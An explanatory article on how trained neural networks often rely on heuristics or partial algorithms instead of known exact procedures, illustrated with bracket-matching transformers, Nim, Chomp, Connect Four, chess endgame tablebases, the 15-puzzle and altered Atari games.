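# When trained neural networks use heuristics instead of the known optimal algorithm

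## What it means for a network to follow an algorithm or a heuristic

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by correcting the network on many examples. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network will take, and for tasks such as recognising a face, nobody knows how to. For some other tasks, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or playing certain simple board games, people already know a procedure that always gives the right answer, so researchers can compare a trained network with a perfect standard. Networks often score close to perfectly on these tasks, but in many cases they do so by using rules that usually work and that give wrong answers on inputs unlike the training examples.

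For example, a network might have to label strings of round brackets as balanced or not. "(())" and "()()" are balanced, but "(()" is not. One reliable procedure starts a counter at zero and reads the string from left to right, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. A shorter procedure checks only that the string has as many opening as closing brackets, which is the same as checking that the counter ends at zero.

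The two procedures give different answers for the string "))((". The counter runs −1, −2, −1, 0. The full procedure rejects the string at the first symbol because the counter is negative, while the shorter one counts two brackets of each type and accepts it.

How much this matters for the network's score depends on how often such strings occur. Suppose they are rare in training, and that a test set of 10,000 strings comes from the same source:

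| Type of string | Number in test set | Right answers from tracking nesting | Right answers from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unequal numbers of brackets | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Equal numbers, wrong order | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 (100%) | 9,950 (99.5%) |

On a second test set, made up of 1,000 strings like "))((", tracking nesting would still score 100%. Counting would score zero.

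### Kinds of solution

The **reference algorithm** of a task is the known procedure that gives the correct or optimal answer on every valid input. For brackets, it is the running counter with both its checks. A **heuristic**, such as counting, is a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs but not all.

A network can also combine heuristics. In a **bag of heuristics**, the contributions of many separate heuristics add up to the network's answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase for the way language models do arithmetic, and contrasts it with both a robust algorithm and memorised answers. A bracket version might give a string two points for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, one point for starting with an opening bracket and one for ending with a closing bracket, and accept any string with four points. This bag correctly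 rejects "))((", which gets only two points, but wrongly accepts "())(()", where the counter falls to −1 at the third symbol. That is its only error among the 15 six-symbol strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. Among forty-symbol strings of the same type, it gets about 22% wrong. A researcher who tried only "))((" would therefore mistakenly conclude that the network tracks nesting.

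A **partial algorithm** is a general procedure that the network carries out, but only for inputs up to a certain size or depth, or of a certain kind. For example, a network might check whether brackets balance by keeping a count that cannot go above ten. If the input is twelve opening brackets followed by twelve closing ones, the count stops at ten and then falls to −2, so the network rejects a balanced string.

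Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also show size limits of this sort. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a transformer trained to count in sequences of up to 50 symbols, whose error rate rose sharply as soon as the sequences became longer. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), transformers trained on bracket strings did well on strings of familiar length and much worse on strings about 16 times as long. Both results fit either a partial algorithm or a set of heuristics tuned to short strings, so failure on long inputs does not show which of the two a network has.

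The remaining possibility is that the network follows an exact algorithm other than the one people expected. For brackets, a procedure could repeatedly delete every adjacent pair "()" until none remain. The string is balanced if nothing is left. This works on every string and doesn't use a counter. If a network followed this procedure, a researcher who searched it for a counter and found none might wrongly report that it uses a heuristic.

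### Why test scores cannot separate them

The **training distribution** consists of the inputs that a network met in training, with the frequencies at which it met them. Developers usually test a network on fresh inputs from this same distribution. Two procedures can earn different scores only on inputs where their answers differ, so for any procedures A and B:

|score of A − score of B| ≤ probability that A and B disagree on a test input

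In the invented test set, that probability is 0.5%. If the distribution never contains a string like "))((", the probability is zero, and a larger test set does not help. If one string in a million is of this type, a test set of 10,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none. Even a visible gap is ambiguous, since a network that tracks nesting but errs at random on one string in 200 would also score 99.5%. A list of the errors would distinguish the two networks.

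An **out-of-distribution state** is a valid input that the training distribution made very rare or never contained. Such inputs expose a problem called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong test scores, and reports that such models behaved very differently in use, with examples from medical imaging, genomics and language processing. This happens because the training objective, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, measures error only on familiar data and so leaves performance on other data undetermined.

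Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested the bracket case by training 270 small transformers on strings for which counting and nesting always give the same label. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of that type. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as pure counting would. Only 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, and 3 of those rejected them all. Changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, could change a network's accuracy on these strings by more than 90 percentage points.

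Another 18 networks accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, which neither rule predicts. This heuristic would be right on only about three-quarters of familiar strings, so the networks cannot have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early training, and that the networks suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, the same network may follow different procedures on different inputs.

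The mix of training examples also affects which rule a network learns, even when no single example favours either rule. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained 100 networks on each of several versions of the bracket data. With the original data, the networks correctly rejected an average of 31% of the wrongly ordered strings. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such strings, but with them in the data, all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. Adding a different type of string, with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, raised the average to about 50%.

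### The parts of a network and how it learns

A network processes its input in stages called **layers**. Each layer receives a list of numbers and passes on a new list of numbers, called activations. A **neuron** computes one activation by multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding up the results and applying a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in its input, such as each word or bracket. **Attention heads** carry information between positions, while neurons work on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, describes how these parts add their outputs to a shared running total. Researchers can therefore examine the contribution of a single part.

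Systems that play games or control an agent often have two further components. A **policy network** gives each possible move a probability, and a **value network** estimates who will win or how much reward will follow. One network can do both jobs, with a shared body and two outputs. Many game programs add **tree search**, which tries out sequences of future moves before choosing a move. The search runs outside the network but uses it to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. Search can hide a network's mistakes, because it may find a winning move to which the policy network gave a low probability. The strength of the whole program is therefore poor evidence about what the network computes.

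Training takes two main forms. In training by imitation, the weights are adjusted so that the network reproduces given answers, such as an expert's moves, correct sums or the next word of a text. In training by reward, the network tries out actions, and the weights are adjusted to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Game systems often train by reward through **self-play**, in which the system plays against itself, so its way of playing determines which positions enter its training distribution. Both forms of training directly grade a network's answers or results, but not the procedure it used to produce them.

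### Tools for looking inside

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for studying a network's internals into those that observe them, such as probes and the logit lens, and those that intervene on them, such as activation patching and ablation.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as the current nesting depth, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

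A network can encode a value without using it to compute its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers. One of its units holds the exact sum of the first two numbers, so a probe can read that sum perfectly, but the weight from this unit to the output is zero. In the controlled tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes also extracted information with high accuracy even when the task did not require that information.

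The **logit lens** passes an intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage to see what the network would answer at that point. If the right answer appears halfway through, the information is present there, but this too doesn't show that the network uses it. Failing to find the answer is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues note, earlier layers may hold information in a form that the output stage isn't suited to read.

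**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. A researcher could run the network on "(())", store its activations, then run it on "))((" with one stored activation swapped in. If the answer changes to "balanced", the output depends on information in that activation.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, to see what depends on it. If accuracy falls, the network was using the component. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that setting the activation to zero can be misleading because it may cause disruptions that never arise in normal operation.

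An intervention shows that the network uses a component on the inputs tested, but other inputs may give a different result. When Li and colleagues forced all the attention heads in their bracket networks to spread their attention evenly, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but changed substantially on the wrongly ordered strings. Backup components may have taken over on the familiar strings, so the absence of an effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

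With enough interventions, researchers can try to isolate a **circuit**, the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. They then measure its **faithfulness**, the share of the full network's behaviour that the proposed circuit or explanation reproduces. Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and say that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. This makes it harder to tell a heuristic from an algorithm, because edge cases are where their outputs differ.

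### When a network counts as following an algorithm

Every network follows an algorithm in the trivial sense that it carries out a long list of multiplications and additions. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes a stricter standard: a program has a succinct algorithm only if the algorithm's description is far smaller than the program. The bracket counter can be described in two sentences, however large the network that carries it out, while a set of thousands of unrelated rules may have no such short description.

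A short description must also match what happens inside. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, spell out what a match requires. Each variable in the algorithm has to correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must have the same effect as changing the variable. They write this as:

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

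Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as running the algorithm with the corresponding intervention.

The reference algorithm for brackets tracks the current depth and keeps a record of whether the depth has ever been negative. Overwriting the record is a better test than overwriting the depth, which would not distinguish nesting from counting because a network that only counts may also keep a running difference between opening and closing brackets. If a researcher runs the network on "(())" but overwrites the part that holds the record with its value from "))((", a network that follows the reference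 algorithm should reject the string, even though its depth still ends at zero. A network that only counts has no such record to overwrite. Passing the test supports the proposed account on the strings tried, though several accounts can fit the same network.

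## Comparing play with exact solutions: Nim, Chomp, Connect Four and chess endgames

Intervening on a network requires access to its internals. In a game whose correct moves are known, researchers can also compare a network with a reference algorithm by looking only at its moves. An **oracle** is a program or table that gives the correct move or exact value for any position. Researchers let an agent play, or show it positions one at a time, and use the oracle to mark each move right or wrong.

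Perfect play means choosing an optimal move in every legal position. Comparing an agent's moves with an exact solution separates perfect play from strong play, which win rates cannot do. A mistake loses a game only if the opponent exploits it, so an agent could beat every available opponent while still making mistakes.

The oracle is a formula for some games and a table for others. A program computes the table backwards from the end of the game, a method that *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, calls retrograde analysis. In chess, the program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the unmarked positions are draws.

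Such tables quickly become too large to compute, so few games have been solved. *Learning to Play* lists Nine Men's Morris, awari and checkers as solved. Nobody has solved chess or Go, but exact solutions exist for parts of them, including all chess positions with up to seven pieces. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved Go problems and suggests using such solutions to judge Go programs. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small games and the last stage of larger ones, and it may not apply to the middle of a chess game.

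### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The reference algorithm writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. The **nim-sum** has a 1 in every column where the count is odd and a 0 where it is even. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by leaving a nim-sum of zero after each move.

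For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the calculation is:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. The only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 9, which makes every column even. For heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, every column is already even, so the nim-sum is 0 and the player to move loses.

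The rule works because any move changes the binary digits of exactly one heap. If all columns are even, the move must make at least one of them odd. If some columns are odd, a player can always shrink one heap to make them all even. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who always leaves zero eventually takes the last counter.

The parity of a count, meaning whether it is odd or even, depends on every item counted. Suppose that one heap is hidden, that it is equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7, and that no other heap is larger than 7. If the visible heaps are 1, 2, 4 and 4, their nim-sum is 3, so the player to move loses only if the hidden heap holds exactly 3 counters. Whatever the visible heaps are, exactly one size of hidden heap makes the player to move lose, so the probability of losing is always one in eight and the visible heaps give no clue to the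 winner. In chess, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually helps to judge who is ahead.

### Champions and experts

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether an agent can discover this rule through self-play. They modeled the agent on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi through self-play. Their agent combined a policy network and a value network with a tree search of 50 to 100 simulations per move. Each simulation follows one line of moves and evaluates the position at its end.

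They distinguish two levels of mastery. A **champion** gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position. An **expert** chooses an optimal move in every position that can arise. In one of their examples, a Nim board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player can win by taking both counters from the larger heap, because the players then take turns removing the 100 single counters and the first player takes the last one. A champion needs to know only that first move. An expert who meets the heap of two later in the game, alongside 57 single counters, has to work out that 57 is odd and take only one counter from the heap of two.

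Zhou and Riis trained agents on Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, then added a heap of 11, and then one of 13. To measure champion play, they rated each new version of an agent by its results against earlier versions. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stalled after about 420 rounds of training.

The measure of expert play was how often the policy network's preferred move, without search, matched a winning move given by the nim-sum. With five heaps, the network did much better than a random choice, at roughly 40%. With seven, it was barely distinguishable from random, even though the agent had improved at beating its earlier versions.

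The value network's accuracy also fell, from 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which Zhou and Riis describe as close to guessing. These figures are hard to interpret because a network that always answered "won" would also score 90% with five heaps. For any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth gives a nim-sum of zero, so exactly 10% of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move. The policy results are better evidence because Zhou and Riis compared them with a suitable baseline.

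### Separating the training method from the network

An agent might fail at Nim because self-play produces poor training data or because the network learns poorly from it. Zhou and Riis tested these explanations by repeating the five-heap training with both networks replaced by lookup tables, which stored a separate entry for every position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, twice that of the policy network, so self-play and search had produced useful information that the network did not learn. The value table did only about as well as the value network.

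In a second control, they kept the network and the training method but changed the rules. One player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out of moves before the opponent. The agent learned this within ten rounds of training. It could therefore learn from the same description of the board, but this control doesn't isolate parity as the cause of the earlier failure, because the new game is also easier in other ways.

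Self-play also trains the value network on some wrong labels. If a player in a winning position makes a mistake and loses, the program labels the earlier position as lost. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied the effect of wrong labels on a simpler task. They trained networks to determine whether strings of 20 to 100 digits contained an odd number of 1s, and counted a run as successful if accuracy passed 95%. Even with correct labels, fewer runs succeeded on longer strings, in line with mathematical results on learning parity. On strings of 100 digits, having more than 5% of the labels wrong impeded learning.

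The difficulty partly depends on how the network receives the board. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, gave networks two successive boards instead of one. If the earlier board had a nim-sum of zero, the current nim-sum depends only on the old and new sizes of the heap the opponent just changed. For example, if the opponent reduces a 4 to a 2 in the losing position above, the new nim-sum is that of 4 and 2, or 6, and taking two counters from the other heap of 4 restores zero. After a million training examples with 20 heaps, a network given both boards learned to restore zero, while one given only the current board had low accuracy. The shortcut fails if the earlier nim-sum was not zero, so a network that relies on it is using a partial algorithm. Riis trained these networks on correct answers, so the experiment does not show that self-play would find the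 shortcut.

### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, carried out a similar comparison on two other games. In Chomp, players start with a rectangular grid and take turns choosing a square, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. As in Nim, both players have the same moves available. Every position s in such a game has a Grundy number:

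g(s) = mex{g(s′) : s′ is reachable from s in one move}

Here mex means the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. For instance, a Nim heap of two counters can become a heap of one or an empty heap, whose Grundy numbers are 1 and 0, so its own Grundy number is 2. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number is 0, so the Chomp oracle searches for moves that lead to 0.

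In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four of their own. The oracle here also counts a slower win or a quicker loss as a mistake, so the agent can be marked wrong without giving up a win.

Kong and colleagues trained one set of agents by self-play alone. For a second set, they added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × oracle loss

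The oracle loss is high when the policy network gives little probability to the optimal moves, and λ sets how much this matters. The search and the rest of the training stayed the same. They then checked 60 full games per agent type and a smaller number of positions reached by random moves:

| | Chomp, 9×10 | Chomp, 10×11 | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves in full games, self-play alone | 60.9% | 47.4% | 78.5% |
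| Optimal moves in full games, with oracle loss | 94.8% | 100% | 84.9% |
| Games without a mistake, self-play alone | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Games without a mistake, with oracle loss | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Optimal moves in random positions, self-play alone | 50.0% | 40.0% | 58.9% |
| Optimal moves in random positions, with oracle loss | 100% | 82.9% | 76.8% |

On both Chomp boards, the agents trained by self-play alone got the first move wrong in every game. They played consistently well only once little of the board remained. This could be because they had learned a partial algorithm for small boards, or because their tree search could reach the end of the game from there. In Connect Four, the first mistake typically came on the first or second move of the game. The oracle loss delayed it by four or five moves on average.

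The agent trained with the oracle loss on the 10×11 board shows the difference between a champion and an expert. It made no mistakes in 793 winning positions from full games, but it chose wrong moves in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that its training may have left it unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches. The sample is small, but the six errors are enough to show that the agent does not play perfectly from every position.

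Self-play alone succeeded on square Chomp boards. In the recorded 9×9 game, the agent's first move left only the top row and the left column, which formed two arms of equal length. It then copied each of the opponent's moves in the other arm, a strategy that always wins from that position. On a 9×10 board, the same first move would leave arms of different lengths, and the opponent could make them equal and start copying instead. Because every copying move on the square board is correct, comparing the agent's moves with the exact solution cannot show whether it only copies or can evaluate any Chomp position.

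Wrong labels also occurred in these games. In Connect Four with self-play alone, the player to move still won 14.4% of the time when the oracle judged that player to be losing. On the 9×10 Chomp board, the figure was 3.1% with self-play alone and 14.0% for the much stronger agent trained with the oracle loss. The frequency of wrong labels therefore does not by itself explain how well an agent plays.

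Kong and colleagues trained for only 10 rounds of 700 games on Chomp and 20 on Connect Four, and they did not vary the size of the search or the network. Longer training might close more of the gap. Supervision from an oracle is available only for games that have already been solved.

### Chess endgames

Parity also matters in some chess positions. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a position that contains a small game of Nim. On one side of the board, whoever moves first loses, so both players need spare pawn moves on the other side. These amount to heaps of three and two, from which a player may take one or two counters at a time. The winning move makes the heaps equal. Leela's policy network gave it a probability of 20.7%, against 50.4% for a losing pawn move, though the search corrected this after a few simulations. Parity may not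 have caused the error, because the policy network also ranked the wrong move first in a position with a simple checkmate in two moves.

Tables of solved endgames, called **tablebases**, allow much larger tests. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them to study mistakes by human players. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, applied them to Leela, counting a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared an early version of the network with a highly trained one. Their counts for six types of four-piece endgame, covering 20.6 million positions, add up to these error rates:

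| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Highly trained network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Even with search, the highly trained network made 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000 positions. In three-piece endgames, it made five mistakes without an outside search and none with one. A chess network may still do some look-ahead internally when it has no outside search.

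Haque and colleagues grouped the positions with a queen against a rook by the number of moves left until checkmate. The network made mistakes more often at distances from checkmate that had fewer positions in the tablebase. This could be because such positions were also rare in training, but Haque and colleagues did not count the training positions.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to a 1% sample of some five-piece endgames and to Stockfish, another leading chess program. Without search, Leela erred in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. The hardest endgame was a bishop and knight against a pawn, where Leela erred in 3.4% of won positions. Sadmine and colleagues set the two programs to similar strength, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for Leela.

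Some errors were surprisingly basic. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, a human would normally capture the pawn if possible. Stockfish's network made few mistakes in this endgame, but the pawn was under attack in 87% of them, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Leela's mistakes showed no such tendency. Patterns like this indicate where a network lacks a reliable rule, but they don't identify the heuristic it uses instead, because many heuristics could produce the same error rate.

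Researchers can build a known rule into a network and measure the errors it causes. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights were designed rather than trained. One used heuristics to play a king and rook against a lone king. It forced checkmate 61.8% of the time against one optimal defender, but only 8.7% of the time when it had to succeed against every possible defence. A second network, with weights derived from the exact solution, always forced checkmate. A network of this kind can therefore represent perfect play in this endgame, so a trained network's mistakes there do not necessarily mean that it is incapable of perfect play.

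### When tree search repairs the network's errors

One reply to these results is that game programs normally use search, and that the complete program's play matters more than the network's alone. Search removed more than 98% of the highly trained Leela network's errors in four-piece endgames. In one position Haque and colleagues examined, the policy network slightly preferred a queen move that only draws. The value network rated the position after the winning move much higher, and the search switched to that move after a few simulations.

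Search depends on the network for guidance, however. In AlphaZero-style programs, each simulation chooses the move a with the highest value of:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far for the move, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N is the total number of simulations from the position, and n(a) is the number that tried this move. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term gives rarely tried moves a bonus proportional to P(a). If one untried move has a hundredth of another's probability, the search needs 10,000 times as many simulations to give it the same bonus.

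Zhou and Riis found that search failed to correct the policy network's mistake on the Nim board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, but the policy network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. Although the value network correctly rated the position after that move as lost, the search tried the winning move only about once in 65,536 simulations and still had not chosen it after 4 million. On a six-heap board, where the policy network was wrong but less confident, the search found the winning move within 65,536 simulations. From the starting position with seven heaps, the policy network rated all moves about equally and the value network rated all the resulting positions near zero, and the search had not singled out any of the three winning moves after 4 million simulations.

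A misleading value network can make search choose a worse move than the policy network would alone. In one pawn endgame, Leela's policy network preferred the winning move, but the search chose a drawing move at 1,600 simulations and returned to the winning one only at about 2,700. In another, the network was also wrong, and the search did not find the right move until about 12,000 simulations. Haque and colleagues report that deeper search eventually corrected such errors in the endgames they examined closely.

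In fuller positions, even the largest practical search may not help. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a chess puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It spent 92.5% of them on a different first move, which the policy network had given twice the probability of the winning one. The winning line gives up material, so its benefit appears only once the search reaches checkmate. Zhou and Riis report a similar failure in a position from an actual game against Stockfish, where Leela missed a checkmate in five moves after more than a million simulations. A traditional search, which doesn't rely on a policy network to choose moves, would typically find it almost at once.

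The search also needs accurate values for the positions it visits, and these positions may differ from the ones the network learned from. Trudeau (2023) points out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that AlphaZero starts its training games from the initial position, which limits the range of positions it meets. The policy network learns from the results of the search, so when the search overlooks a winning move in training, that move is also missing from the examples that could have taught the network to consider it.

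## Testing agents under changed conditions: Atari games, sliding puzzles and street maps

Most tasks have no oracle to give the best action. For example, nobody has computed it for every screen of a video game, so researchers cannot mark an agent's moves one by one as they can in Nim. They can instead change the task and measure the agent's score again. A useful change breaks a heuristic the agent may be using, but leaves the reference solution working or makes the task easier. The wrongly ordered bracket strings were a test of this kind.

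Making a task harder is less informative because even a sound method may then score lower. Researchers also have to guess which heuristic to break. They can instead train an adversarial opponent to find an agent's failures, but people chose the changes in all the tests below.

### A sliding puzzle that is too easy

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model to solve the puzzle by imitating a conventional solving program. The program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote out each solution as a sequence of symbols. The first 16 symbols gave the starting board, the following symbols named the tiles to move, and the last symbol marked the puzzle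 as solved. The model learned to predict the next symbol.

The model produced exactly the teacher's sequence of moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards. It solved two of the other four with a different sequence and failed on two. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion solvable arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to output the final symbol. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not indicate the errors.

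Both boards are valid inputs, but random scrambling almost never produces them. In the solved position, the empty square is in a corner and has only two neighbouring tiles, so only two boards are one move from solved. Counting the solved board, that makes three boards out of 10.5 trillion, and the chance that a million random scrambles include any of them is about one in 3.5 million. Boards within 20 moves of the solution make up only about one in three million, so the training set probably had no starting board that easy. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect at difficulty levels common in training and fell sharply on easier boards.

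The training data did contain nearly solved boards in another form, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. There, though, the model's input is a scrambled starting board and a long list of moves. The model almost always finished such sequences correctly, so its choice of move depended on how the input presented the board, whereas a correct solving procedure needs only the current position. The model may have learned a partial algorithm for well-scrambled boards or a large set of heuristics suited to them, and this test does not distinguish the two.

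### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this type on many games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They used the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that has long been a standard benchmark for agents trained by reward. The games' source code is not public, so they altered values in the console's memory while the games ran. Their collection of changes, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

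Many variations make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, one variation lines the blocks up and holds them still. Other changes are cosmetic or tiny. One moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with several widely used methods. DQN trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action, while PPO adjusts a policy network directly. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex network. These agents receive the screen as raw pixels. The researchers also tested object-centric agents, most of which receive a list of objects and their properties instead. All the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original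 game.

Every type of agent scored significantly lower on a set of about 30 variations of 17 games than on the originals. IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average. The overall drop was smallest, at 20%, for object-centric agents that choose their moves with a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests.

To compare the agents with people, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 participants online and selected one variation of each of 15 games. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations, with large increases on 11. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other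 pixel-based agents generally lost more.

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the drops don't estimate the effect of a typical change. Participants also played the variation last, after more practice, although tiredness may have made them play worse.

A more basic objection is that a changed game is a new task, for which nobody trained the agents. People already know that a stationary car is easy to avoid. A network trained only on moving cars may score low because its training never covered stationary ones, rather than because it used a shortcut in the original game. Traffic never stops in the original Freeway, so even a perfect method for that game might fail when it does. The objection does not apply to the 15-puzzle, because an almost solved board is a legal position in the same game,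 and any correct algorithm would handle it.

Changes of colour raise a similar problem, because an agent with a sound strategy can fail if its network no longer recognises the objects on the screen. Visual changes had little effect on the object-centric agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in their performance, so poor object recognition cannot explain all the failures.

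### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Researchers first tried to find out which objects an agent relies on by using **saliency maps**, images that highlight the parts of the screen to which a network's output is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and calculated:

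S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blurred patch, and π gives the policy network's scores for the possible moves. A large S means that blurring the patch changes these scores a lot.

The agent trained by Greydanus and colleagues beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was carrying out a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent were predictable, and that it would not be robust. They based this inference on the map, not on a test with a different opponent.

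Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can read and found a different shortcut. These were the decision-tree agents that later had the smallest drop on HackAtari. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a small delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are over 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

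Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it went on playing. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary pixel-based agents then scored about as poorly as random play. A second variation keeps the opponent visible but freezes its paddle after it returns the ball. The ball moves as before, so an agent that tracks it should have no trouble, but one that copies the opponent's height will miss. Blüml and colleagues report that performance drops here too. Freezing the paddle is a better-controlled test than hiding the opponent because every object stays on the screen.

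The new-task objection is weaker here than in Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the objects available to the decision-tree agents, and the resulting agents could play both the original game and the version with an invisible opponent. Information about the ball and the agent's own paddle is therefore enough for both. The evidence is less direct for the pixel-based agents. They failed when the opponent disappeared, but they had no decision tree showing their rule, and the unfamiliar screen might have disrupted them in some other way.

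Saliency maps would not have revealed the problem. For the pixel-based agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong. A saliency map can show that an object affects the output without showing how the network uses it.

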